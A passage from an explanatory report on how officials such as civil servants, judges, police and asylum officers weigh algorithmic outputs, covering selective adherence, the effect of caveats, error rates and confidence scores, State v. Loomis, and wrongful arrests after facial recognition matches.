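In study 2, 12.3% of participants followed the score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively, when it matches a stereotype, whether it comes from an algorithm or from experts. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by having predicted the direction beforehand. The difference was also only one percentage point for the algorithm's scores, much smaller than for the consultants' scores. The gap between those two differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce selective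 adherence, but it provides little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

The pattern reversed in study 3, where civil servants were less likely to follow a low score against the teacher with the Moroccan name, regardless of where the score came from.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were reacting to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its features, to pick out applications with a high risk of fraud. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask for more information. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, disproportionately families of foreign descent, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination in both the automated selection and the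 officials' own investigations.

The survey of civil servants began on 2 February 2021, after a parliamentary report in December 2020 and the government's resignation in mid-January. A third of the respondents mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

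This fits the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. The participants belonged to a survey panel with links to the Dutch government, and they may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, even though the survey was anonymous. They were also older than the citizens in the earlier studies, and most were men. The researchers had no earlier survey of civil servants to compare with, so they can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of asking different people. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade over time.

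### Police officers, judges and other officials

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a similar experiment with retired police officers and members of the public. Combining written and visual explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. An agency that measured only staff trust in a tool could mistake greater trust for better decisions.

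Following advice that matches one's own judgement can be reasonable. An experienced officer's intuition may be good evidence, and a recommendation that agrees with it is then more likely to be right. As with the two officers who start at 8% and 30%, people with different first impressions can weigh the same output correctly and reach different decisions. Selective adherence is clearly an error when people change how much weight they give an output depending on whether they like the result. An asylum officer would make this error if she treated a dialect report that contradicted an applicant's account as strong evidence of a lie, but dismissed a report that supported it as the result of rehearsal.

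Selten and colleagues point out that officers who rely on their own judgement can correct faulty recommendations. But for the same reason, a fair system may do little to correct biased officers, who can set aside the recommendations that conflict with their bias.

Court records from Kentucky suggest that judges behave similarly. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount, Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 reform that required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release defendants awaiting trial. Releases rose at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low-risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Since this was not an experiment, the judges may have been responding to differences between the cases that the scores did not capture. Green and Chen found a comparable pattern in experiments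 with members of the public, who followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one.

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools. They most often described combining the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Their use seemed to depend on factors such as how well they understood the tool, whether they saw value in it and whether they could modify it. BAMF staff gave Scheel a similar impression when they described the dialect software as a rough compass.

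These interviews help explain why officials reject a tool, but they are weaker evidence about deference. People can describe the weight they think they give an output, which may differ from the weight they actually give it. Skitka's students rated their aid as less accurate than it was, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### An output against a person's word

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to Karim's situation. In it, 986 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Another 2,040 people each read one statement and judged whether it was true, knowing that half of all the statements were false. These readers earned 50 pence for a correct judgement, and they knew that a writer was certain of a bonus only if the reader did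 not call the statement false.

The researchers trained software to detect the false statements from the text. It was right 67% of the time. It labelled 81% of false statements as false, but also 47% of true ones. A "false" label therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. Since half the statements were false, a reader who saw the label should have put the chance of a lie at 63%.

Some readers judged the statement without the software, some saw its output whether they wanted it or not, and others could buy the output for 5 pence.

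| Readers | Software's label | Readers who called the statement false |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the software | None | 19% |
| Saw the output without asking | True | 13% |
| Saw the output without asking | False | 40% |
| Bought the output | True | 6% |
| Bought the output | False | 85% |

Readers without the software rarely called anyone a liar, and their judgements were no better than chance. Those who saw the output without asking for it were right 56% of the time, but they would have done better by following it every time. A flagged statement had a 63% chance of being false, so a reader who cared only about her own bonus should have called every flagged statement false. By that standard, most readers under-used the output. Some may have been reluctant to risk costing a truthful writer money.

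The same behaviour would be dangerous in a group where lies are rare. Suppose the software had the same error rates for asylum applicants, and 8% of their accounts were false. Of 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 433 of the 920 truthful ones and 65 of the 80 untruthful ones, so about 13% of the flagged accounts would be false. If officers disbelieved 85% of flagged applicants, as the readers who bought the output did, they would disbelieve about 368 truthful people to catch 55 false accounts. Officers might well be more careful than the readers, who were judging weekend plans and could not ask questions. According to Advanced Science News' *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds*, the researchers advise policymakers to reconsider using lie detection for asylum claims.

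About a third of readers chose to buy the output when they could. These readers do not seem to have been much more suspicious than the others to begin with. In a separate group, the researchers accepted requests for the output but withheld it. In that group, 28% of the readers who had asked for the output called the statement false, compared with 21% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

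Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that when everyone saw the output, the people who would not have asked for it ignored it. If 31% of readers followed a "false" label as often as the buyers did, and the rest judged as if they had not seen it, about 40% of all readers would call a flagged statement false, which fits the observed result. But paying for advice may also make people feel committed to using it. The researchers note that free software might attract more users who follow it less closely.

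This distinction matters for how agencies introduce tools. BAMF officers usually receive the dialect report without asking for it. Under the interior ministry's draft law, staff would choose when to run an internet search on an applicant. They might follow the search result far more readily than the dialect report, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The flight experiment measured only how people responded to wrong instructions, so it could detect over-reliance but not under-use. The radiology experiment included both good and bad AI predictions and compared the doctors with a benchmark, so it could detect both. If DIAS officers took part in both kinds of study, the first might show that they follow too many false alarms, and the second that they still give the reports too little weight overall.

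People also behave differently when the contrary evidence is in plain view. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one aircraft engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and mostly followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulator had probably failed to check their instruments, rather than read and disbelieved them. The school board experiment also presented both kinds of evidence side by side, and most participants overrode the score.

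Karim's officer is in a harder position. The printout is in the file before Karim comes in, but much of the evidence that could outweigh it, such as his description of the school and the flooded road, doesn't exist until she asks for it. An officer who would weigh his answers fairly could still make a commission error by ending the interview too soon.

Workload makes over-reliance more likely. Students in the flight simulator had to keep moving the joystick while they watched the gauges, whereas school board participants made one decision from one table. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention. An officer with a backlog of cases and a deadline also has competing tasks, although she can stop to think, which a pilot often can't.

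Familiarity with an aid may also affect how much people rely on it. The students used the simulator's aid, which was usually right, for 100 events, while participants in the Dutch school board studies encountered their algorithm once. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well. Officers could come to trust DIAS too easily. It supports about four out of five accounts, and if most accounts are true, officers will mostly see it agree with truthful people, as they would if it agreed with everyone.

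Finally, whether people accept automated advice depends on which conclusion they are reluctant to reach. In the lie-detection experiment, readers who saw the output without asking for it accepted 87% of "true" labels but only 40% of "false" ones, because most people hesitate to accuse a stranger of lying. An official who assumes nothing about an applicant without papers may not share that hesitation. She could show the opposite pattern, readily accepting reports that contradict the applicant's account and giving little weight to those that support it. To find out, an agency would have to record how much each kind of report changes its officers' estimates.

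## Whether warnings and error rates change the weight people give

Agencies that worry about officers trusting a tool too much usually attach a caveat to its output. This costs little and leaves the tool in use. The note on Karim's printout is one example. Other caveats contain more information:

| Kind of caveat | Example for Karim's printout | What an officer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Indication only" | Look for further evidence before deciding |
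| Error rate | "Contradicts 15% of true claims" | Work out how much weight such outputs deserve in general |
| Confidence score | "71%" | Give this output more or less weight than others |
| Warning about known defects | "No samples from the north of country A" | Discount the output for people from the north, or ask them about their dialect |

A caveat can lead the officer to give the output less weight. In the rough calculation for DIAS, a contradicting report should have raised the chance of a false account from 8% to 37%. An officer who gave it half that weight, by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, would reach only about 18%. A caveat could also leave her at 37% but prompt her to look for evidence she would otherwise have skipped. Or it could raise her threshold for acting, so that with the same belief she wants to be surer before she refuses anyone.

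The label mainly affects the threshold and the search for evidence, because it sets a rule for the decision without indicating how often the software is wrong. An error rate directly affects the discount. It could also raise the threshold if it makes an officer realise how many truthful people the software contradicts. A low confidence score justifies a larger discount in that particular case and can help show where an extra hour of questions would be most useful. A warning about a defect could have any of these effects, provided the officer can tell whether it applies to Karim.

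### Less trust and better decisions

Officers might say in a survey that they trust a tool less after reading a caveat, yet still decide cases exactly as before. Their decisions might also change without improving. A caveat that appears on every output doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so officers may discount accurate and inaccurate ones equally.

In the DIAS calculation, the software contradicted 190 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 120 were truthful. Suppose that officers would normally disbelieve 60% of the people it contradicts. Two invented caveats could change this as follows:

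| | Truthful applicants disbelieved (of 120) | Untruthful applicants disbelieved (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 72 | 42 |
| Caveat that produces a uniform discount | 36 | 21 |
| Caveat that helps officers recognise false alarms | 24 | 42 |

With the uniform discount, officers disbelieve fewer people, but 63% of those they disbelieve are truthful, the same share as without a caveat. This may still be an improvement if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful grant.

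However, a uniform discount also applies to reports that support an applicant. On the assumptions used earlier, an officer who thinks half of all applicants lie should put the chance that an applicant is lying at about 10% after a supporting DIAS report. If a caveat leads her to give the report half weight, she will put it at about 25%. The phrase "only an indication" may therefore hurt truthful applicants whose dialect the software identified correctly.

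### Labels and expressions of doubt

Developers can add short expressions of doubt to a language model's answers. These expressions work somewhat like the label on Karim's printout. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes two encouraging results. Zhou and colleagues found that people were more likely to verify an answer when it included a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues found that wording doubt in the first person reduced over-reliance on wrong answers.

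*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, in which hedged answers made users less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but no more accurate. Users seem to have discounted right and wrong answers alike. One possible explanation for the difference is that a hedge helps when it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. BAMF treats every DIAS report as an indication, whether the top score is 51% or 95%, so that label can't help officers tell right results from wrong ones. An officer who has seen the same sentence on several hundred reports may also stop reading it.

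Skitka's flight simulator experiment is rough evidence that a general warning may have little effect. Her students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could make mistakes. Every student with the aid knew this, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed even more without the warning.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* points out that many experiments also record only whether people accept or reject an answer, and so miss gradual changes in belief. If a caveat lowers a reader's confidence in an answer from 90% to 60% but they still accept it, the data look the same as if they had ignored the caveat. This matters for labels because an officer may need several pieces of evidence to reach a conclusion, and a small change in the weight she gives one can affect how she sees the next.

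### Stated accuracy

An error rate, or the accuracy figure that agencies more often publish, gives people some basis for deciding how much to rely on a tool, but they may not use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. They answered questions alone, then saw the system's answer, and finally an explanation of it.

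Seeing the system's answer raised participants' accuracy considerably, but only to 49.8%. If the system was right as often as the researchers had told them, they would have done far better by copying it every time. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the system's answers. The explanations then raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on the study's scale without making participants more accurate.

Participants who were more confident at the start were also less likely to switch to a conflicting answer from the system. Each additional point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%, so two points reduced them by about two thirds. This is sensible if confident people are usually right. But an officer who is wrongly certain that Karim is lying might also resist a report that supports him, and she could easily justify doing so by citing a published error rate.

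Research on stated accuracy goes back to *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). In large randomised experiments, the researchers told laypeople how accurate a model had been on held-out data, meaning data not used to build it, and then showed them how well it performed in practice. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants changed their own predictions to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what participants observed.

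Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added confidence scores for individual predictions. These scores changed how accurate laypeople thought the model was, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether they followed its predictions, especially once they had seen it perform.

Participants in these experiments learned the right answer, which asylum officers rarely do. Without it, an officer can't use experience to correct a misleading accuracy figure. She may instead judge the software by how often it agrees with her. If she disbelieves too many applicants, software that also rates too many as not credible will seem accurate to her.

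Information about a system's performance can also increase reliance on it. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) tested 175 adults on comparing crowd sizes and identifying similar-looking animals. All four kinds of information tested about the system increased participants' trust in its recommendations. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right on their own, even when they could see that the system's confidence was low.

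This can be rational. Someone who expected a tool to be right 70% of the time should rely on it more after learning that the figure is 87%. An error rate should reduce the weight people give an output only if they had thought the tool was more accurate than it is. An agency that publishes a true error rate to make its officers more careful may therefore make them less careful.

### Error rates and mock jurors

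Jurors are a useful comparison because they often begin with strong opinions about forensic methods. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) recruited 897 laypeople online to act as jurors. Participants read judicial instructions and an examiner's written testimony about either a fingerprint comparison or a new technique for comparing voices. Some read testimony that included error rates or likelihood ratios.

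As the researchers expected, jurors gave less weight to voice comparison than to fingerprint evidence. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times higher with fingerprints. For example, if half the jurors who read about the voice comparison had voted guilty, about 88% of those who read about fingerprints would have done so.

Learning the error rate reduced guilty votes among jurors who read about fingerprint evidence (odds ratio 0.32), but not among those who read about voice evidence. In the same imaginary jury, guilty votes on fingerprint evidence would fall from 88% to about 69%. Garrett and colleagues concluded that jurors adjust the weight they give forensic evidence according to how reliable they already think it is. The error rate may have surprised jurors who thought fingerprints were infallible, while those who read about voice evidence may already have suspected it was unreliable.

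An error rate can change verdicts, but a changed verdict is weak evidence that jurors give a match the weight it deserves. Suppose a suspect denies that a recorded voice is his, and a voice-comparison method detects nearly every true match. A match has a likelihood ratio of about 100 if the method wrongly matches 1% of innocent people, but only about 10 if it wrongly matches 10%. Jurors who follow the numbers should respond very differently in the two cases. A guilty vote hides much of that difference, because a juror with other strong evidence might convict either way. Researchers would learn more by asking jurors how probable it is that the voice is the suspect's, before and after the testimony, and comparing the change with the one Bayes' rule gives.

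Experts also disagree about which number to give. *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* (2022) compares testimony about likelihood ratios with testimony about performance and error rates, to see which gives people a better calibrated understanding of the evidence. These numbers can differ greatly. Suppose an examiner calculates that only one innocent person in a million would match by coincidence, but laboratories report a false match once in 100 comparisons because of mistakes such as swapped samples. The chance of a reported match for an innocent person is then about 1 in 100, and the likelihood ratio for the report is about 100 instead of a million, so a juror who hears only the larger number will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

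The same problem could affect a dialect report if an employee attached it to the wrong file. A likelihood ratio based only on the speech model would leave out that risk. Even a correct ratio might be hard for officers to use. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, found that existing research does not establish which presentation legal decision-makers understand best.

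### Confidence scores and displayed uncertainty

A confidence score varies from case to case, so in principle it can help people find the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on whether the level of detail matters. Researchers displayed a language model's uncertainty about a whole answer, about the relations it described, or about individual tokens (words and word fragments).

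Showing token-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. The other two displays made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw uncertainty about relations also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, but they didn't agree with it more often.

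Showing uncertainty can discourage people from looking for other evidence. A detailed breakdown may give the impression that someone has already done the checking. If officers respond similarly, they could ask fewer questions about a report that says "85% Gulf, 10% Levantine, 5% Maghrebi" than about one with a single label, even though the breakdown gives them more information about which dialects the software might have confused.

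Changes in confidence are also a poor measure of success. In an experiment with about 200 participants, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. The effect was moderately strong statistically (a partial eta squared of .12, meaning the AI's certainty accounted for about 12% of the variation left after the other factors), but average confidence differed by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the uncertainty did not significantly change people's confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

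*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study, found that people were more confident with a design that omitted uncertainty than with one that displayed it. Their confidence was not significantly associated with how well they performed the task.

Even a good confidence score helps only if people know what to do when it is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. They also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence, so when they rejected its advice, they had no better answer of their own. Similarly, uncertain AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

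Karim's officer might do better than these participants, because she could respond to a low score by turning to evidence that a poor telephone line doesn't affect, such as his description of the school. Experiments in which the person and the software examine the same material may underestimate how much a confidence score can help someone who can also conduct an interview.

Some recent results suggest that details people can check help them more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI systems. Displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to a system's answer, but explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, in which explanations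 made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies.

Sources and inconsistencies are useful because they relate to the specific answer the reader is judging. A dialect report could list the sounds that led to its result, so an officer could ask Karim where he learned to speak that way. But they would have to be sounds that she or a linguist could check. Otherwise, the list would be another explanation that makes wrong results as convincing as right ones.

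### The warning in *State v. Loomis*

American courts have tried a more detailed warning. COMPAS is a program that uses defendants' criminal files and an interview to score how likely they are to reoffend, on scales from one to ten. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. His pre-sentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales.

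The report already carried a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge still mentioned the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept its method secret and partly because the scores described groups instead of him.

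The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected his appeal but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also can't be the determining factor in deciding whether the community can safely supervise an offender. A judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

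- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program calculates scores or weighs factors;
- the scores rely on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
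- the developer intended COMPAS for the corrections department and not for sentencing.

The judges thought that this information would help sentencing courts assess the scores' accuracy and give them appropriate weight. They also expected courts to use their discretion in each case. As an example, they cited guidance in which corrections staff were expected to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances that the tool had missed. However, staff could override 10% of the scores without choosing the ones that are wrong.

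Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) objected that encouraging judges to be sceptical does little to help them decide how much to discount a score. The warning mentions "questions" about minority offenders without describing how serious those questions are or naming the studies that raised them. According to one analysis the article cites, COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones.

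An invented example shows why the size of the problem matters. Suppose COMPAS gives a high-risk label to 60% of people who go on to reoffend, whatever their race. Among defendants who do not reoffend, it gives the label to 20% of those who are white and 40% of those who are black. The label is then three times as common among white reoffenders as among other white defendants, but only 1.5 times as common among black reoffenders as among other black defendants. A judge who reads only that studies have "raised questions" can't tell whether the difference is this large or barely noticeable.

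The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a California study in which COMPAS scored 0.70, the conventional standard, for predicting reoffending in general, but scored lower for violent reoffending. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The required warning includes neither result. In the court's defence, it had no figure for Wisconsin and said it was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the research. It also wanted later reports to update the warning as better data became available.

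The Harvard Law Review doubted that judges could work out how much to discount COMPAS scores. The developer did not disclose its method, and one of the justices, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The journal also expected the warning to be weakened by anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number one has just seen, even if it is poor evidence. A judge could accept every criticism of COMPAS and still impose a longer sentence after seeing a high score, without realising that the score had influenced him.

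In Loomis's case, the justices concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. The judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. Like Karim's officer, he couldn't easily know how he would have decided without scores he had already seen. But his claim may well have been true, since Loomis had a long criminal record and the judge disbelieved his account of the shooting.

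The argument also leaves the purpose of the scores unclear. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that the court praised risk assessments for improving outcomes but upheld the sentence because the assessment in this case had made no difference. If the scores are useful, they should sometimes change a sentence, and judges then need to know how much weight to give them.

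### A test of the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings directly in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, using 878 American laypeople with jury experience. For each of fifty past cases, participants estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

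The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but didn't change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. People can reasonably change an estimate without changing their decision, since someone who would refuse bail above a 50% risk should refuse it at both 75% and 65%. But fifty cases would probably include some close to most people's thresholds, so a large change in the estimates should have changed some decisions.

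Results were essentially the same when the researchers replaced the warnings' legal wording with plain language and when they also told participants that the predictions had low accuracy. This weakens the suggestion that an error rate alone would have fixed the Wisconsin warning. The missing number is still a fair criticism, because without one even a careful judge has no basis for deciding how much to discount a prediction.

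In most versions of the experiment, participants decided once before seeing the prediction and again afterwards, which might have made them reluctant to change their minds. But the warnings also had no effect on bail decisions in a version where participants decided only after seeing the prediction.

Feedback on past cases, together with payment for correct answers, had a small, weakly significant effect. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants became significantly less likely to follow the advice. This was worse than discounting all the advice equally, because the warnings made people ignore it more often when it was closer to the truth.

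Judges may respond differently from these participants. They know more about sentencing, see the defendant in person and have to justify their decisions in writing. They also have reasons of their own to rely on a score. The Harvard Law Review notes that some states require judges to use risk assessments, and that the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposed criminal laws, endorses sentencing based on such evidence. A judge may also worry about having to explain the release of someone with a high score if that person commits another crime, and a list of the tool's defects may not ease that worry much.

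## How police and tribunals have used outputs that came with caveats

American police departments that use facial recognition often give detectives a firmer caveat than the Wisconsin warning to judges. They say that a match is a lead to investigate and can't justify an arrest by itself. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime.

The rule suits how the software works. A detective uploads a face from surveillance video, and the program searches a database of licence photos or police mugshots for the most similar faces. It usually returns candidates whether or not the culprit is in the database, so someone still has to find out whether any of them was involved in the crime.

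### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Facial recognition software matched an image from the shop's cameras to the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who lived in a nearby suburb. Williams told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that the image was grainy. The state police sent the match to Detroit on a sheet marked in capital letters as only an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest.

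Detroit police put Williams's photo in a line-up with photos of five other men and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams, and a detective used her choice to apply for an arrest warrant. Williams later sued, alleging that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the application, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him.

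In January 2020, officers arrested Williams at his home in front of his wife and two children and kept him in custody overnight. He told the detectives that he was not the man in the picture. Nobody asked him where he had been during the theft. He later found a video he had posted from his car at about that time, on his way home from work. Prosecutors dropped the case.

### Why the line-up added so little

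Police had a facial recognition match and a witness against Williams, but the two were not independent evidence. A line-up is a good test only if an innocent suspect has no special reason to look like the culprit. An innocent person suspected because of a tip or a fingerprint may look nothing like the culprit, whereas facial recognition picks people out because they resemble him. ACLU of Georgia points out that the other photos usually show people who look less like the culprit, so witnesses tend to choose the match. It attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

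Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect from an ordinary line-up 10% of the time. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 6 against a suspect who denies being there. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom software found among millions of photos, she might pick him 50% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.2. A detective who thought the match had a 30% chance of being right should raise that to 72% after an ordinary identification, but only to 34% after this one.

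Williams's line-up was probably even weaker evidence. The contractor compared his photo with the surveillance video, as the software had already done, so treating her choice as separate evidence counted the same comparison twice. A witness who saw the thief in person might have remembered his height or voice, which the software didn't use. But photos are a poor way to test such memories, and a witness with a vague memory may choose the face that looks most similar.

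### What the known cases can show

The Washington Post's January 2025 investigation, *Arrested by AI*, examined eight wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches. Seven of the eight people were Black. According to Fortune (2025), police did not check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Some officers treated an uncorroborated result as conclusive, calling it a "100% match".

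These counts show how the arrests went wrong, but not how often detectives fail to check an alibi. When a detective checks an alibi and it holds up, there is no wrongful arrest for a journalist to find. Even if detectives checked 90% of alibis, most wrongful arrests would still come from the other 10%.

The newspaper's review of police records is better evidence of how common it is for police to arrest people on the basis of a match alone. Best of AI's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a summary of the investigation, reports that 15 of the 23 departments with available records had done this, often against their own policies. They may not have done it routinely, and some of the people they arrested may have been guilty, but written rules often failed to prevent the practice.

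Nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrest from the known cases. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen, but the Post warned that the eight cases it found were probably a small sample because most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software, according to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025). Suspects who don't know about a match can't blame it for their arrest, and innocent people who plead guilty may never be counted.

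The total number of facial recognition matches is also unknown, so the eight wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that an earlier Post investigation obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from departments in 15 states. Dividing eight by 1,000 would be meaningless, because the wrongful arrests didn't all come from those records and nobody has established who was guilty in the other cases. A department could get a much better estimate by following every match its detectives received in one year until the case ended.

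More recent cases resemble the earlier ones. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a match and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Location data from his phone placed him miles away, and prosecutors dropped the case that summer. In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. Police could have checked both alibis within hours.

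### Detroit's new rules

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). In the *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), the city also agreed to enforce new police directives on facial recognition and line-ups. Under the main terms listed in ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match or a photo line-up that directly follows one, and they may not hold a line-up based solely on a match.

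The ban on such line-ups matters most because, without it, a detective barred from arresting on a match alone could still put the matched person in a line-up, obtain an identification and arrest on that, as happened in Detroit in 2019. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and says it led to every known wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

The city had already tried a weaker remedy. Its police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Williams's arrest it had created a facial recognition policy requiring three independent sign-offs. In 2023, officers nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a match and a line-up. Reviewers who compare two photographs can reject a poor match, but an innocent lookalike will pass, and none of the photos would have shown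 that Woodruff was pregnant.

The settlement also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition, so that someone with a reason to question the match knows about it. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, it includes an audit of all cases since 2017 in which Detroit officers used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit should give a better measure of how often errors occur than any list of known victims, although it will miss arrests made without a warrant.

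### Mobile Fortify

Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports people, carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a person and searches government databases for the face. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to his statement, which Common Dreams reprints, officers may disregard a birth certificate or other proof of citizenship when the app identifies someone as a foreigner.

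If this is ICE's policy, it reverses the usual order of evidence. BAMF officers must follow a passport that proves identity and nationality even if it conflicts with the phone data report. But the public evidence for ICE's policy is second-hand. Thompson's account is specific, and he was in a position to know, but he also opposes the app and has introduced a bill to ban its use outside ports of entry. ACLU of Maine qualified his claim with "If true". Just Futures Law (2026), an advisory for immigrants, attributes the policy directly to ICE officials, but it uses Thompson's wording and is probably not separate confirmation.

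There is firmer evidence that the app makes mistakes. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony by an official from Customs and Border Protection, which also uses the app. In 2025, officers in Oregon scanned a woman they had detained, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. A rule that every match is definitive would have given her two identities. The testimony doesn't establish how often such errors happen, or whether officers have trusted a match over a genuine birth certificate.

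Even a correct match would not settle whether someone may stay in the country, because it only links a face to a record, and the record may be wrong or out of date. For example, someone who recently became a citizen could correctly match an old immigration file, and an officer who relied on that file would be wrong about their status.

### The English-test affair

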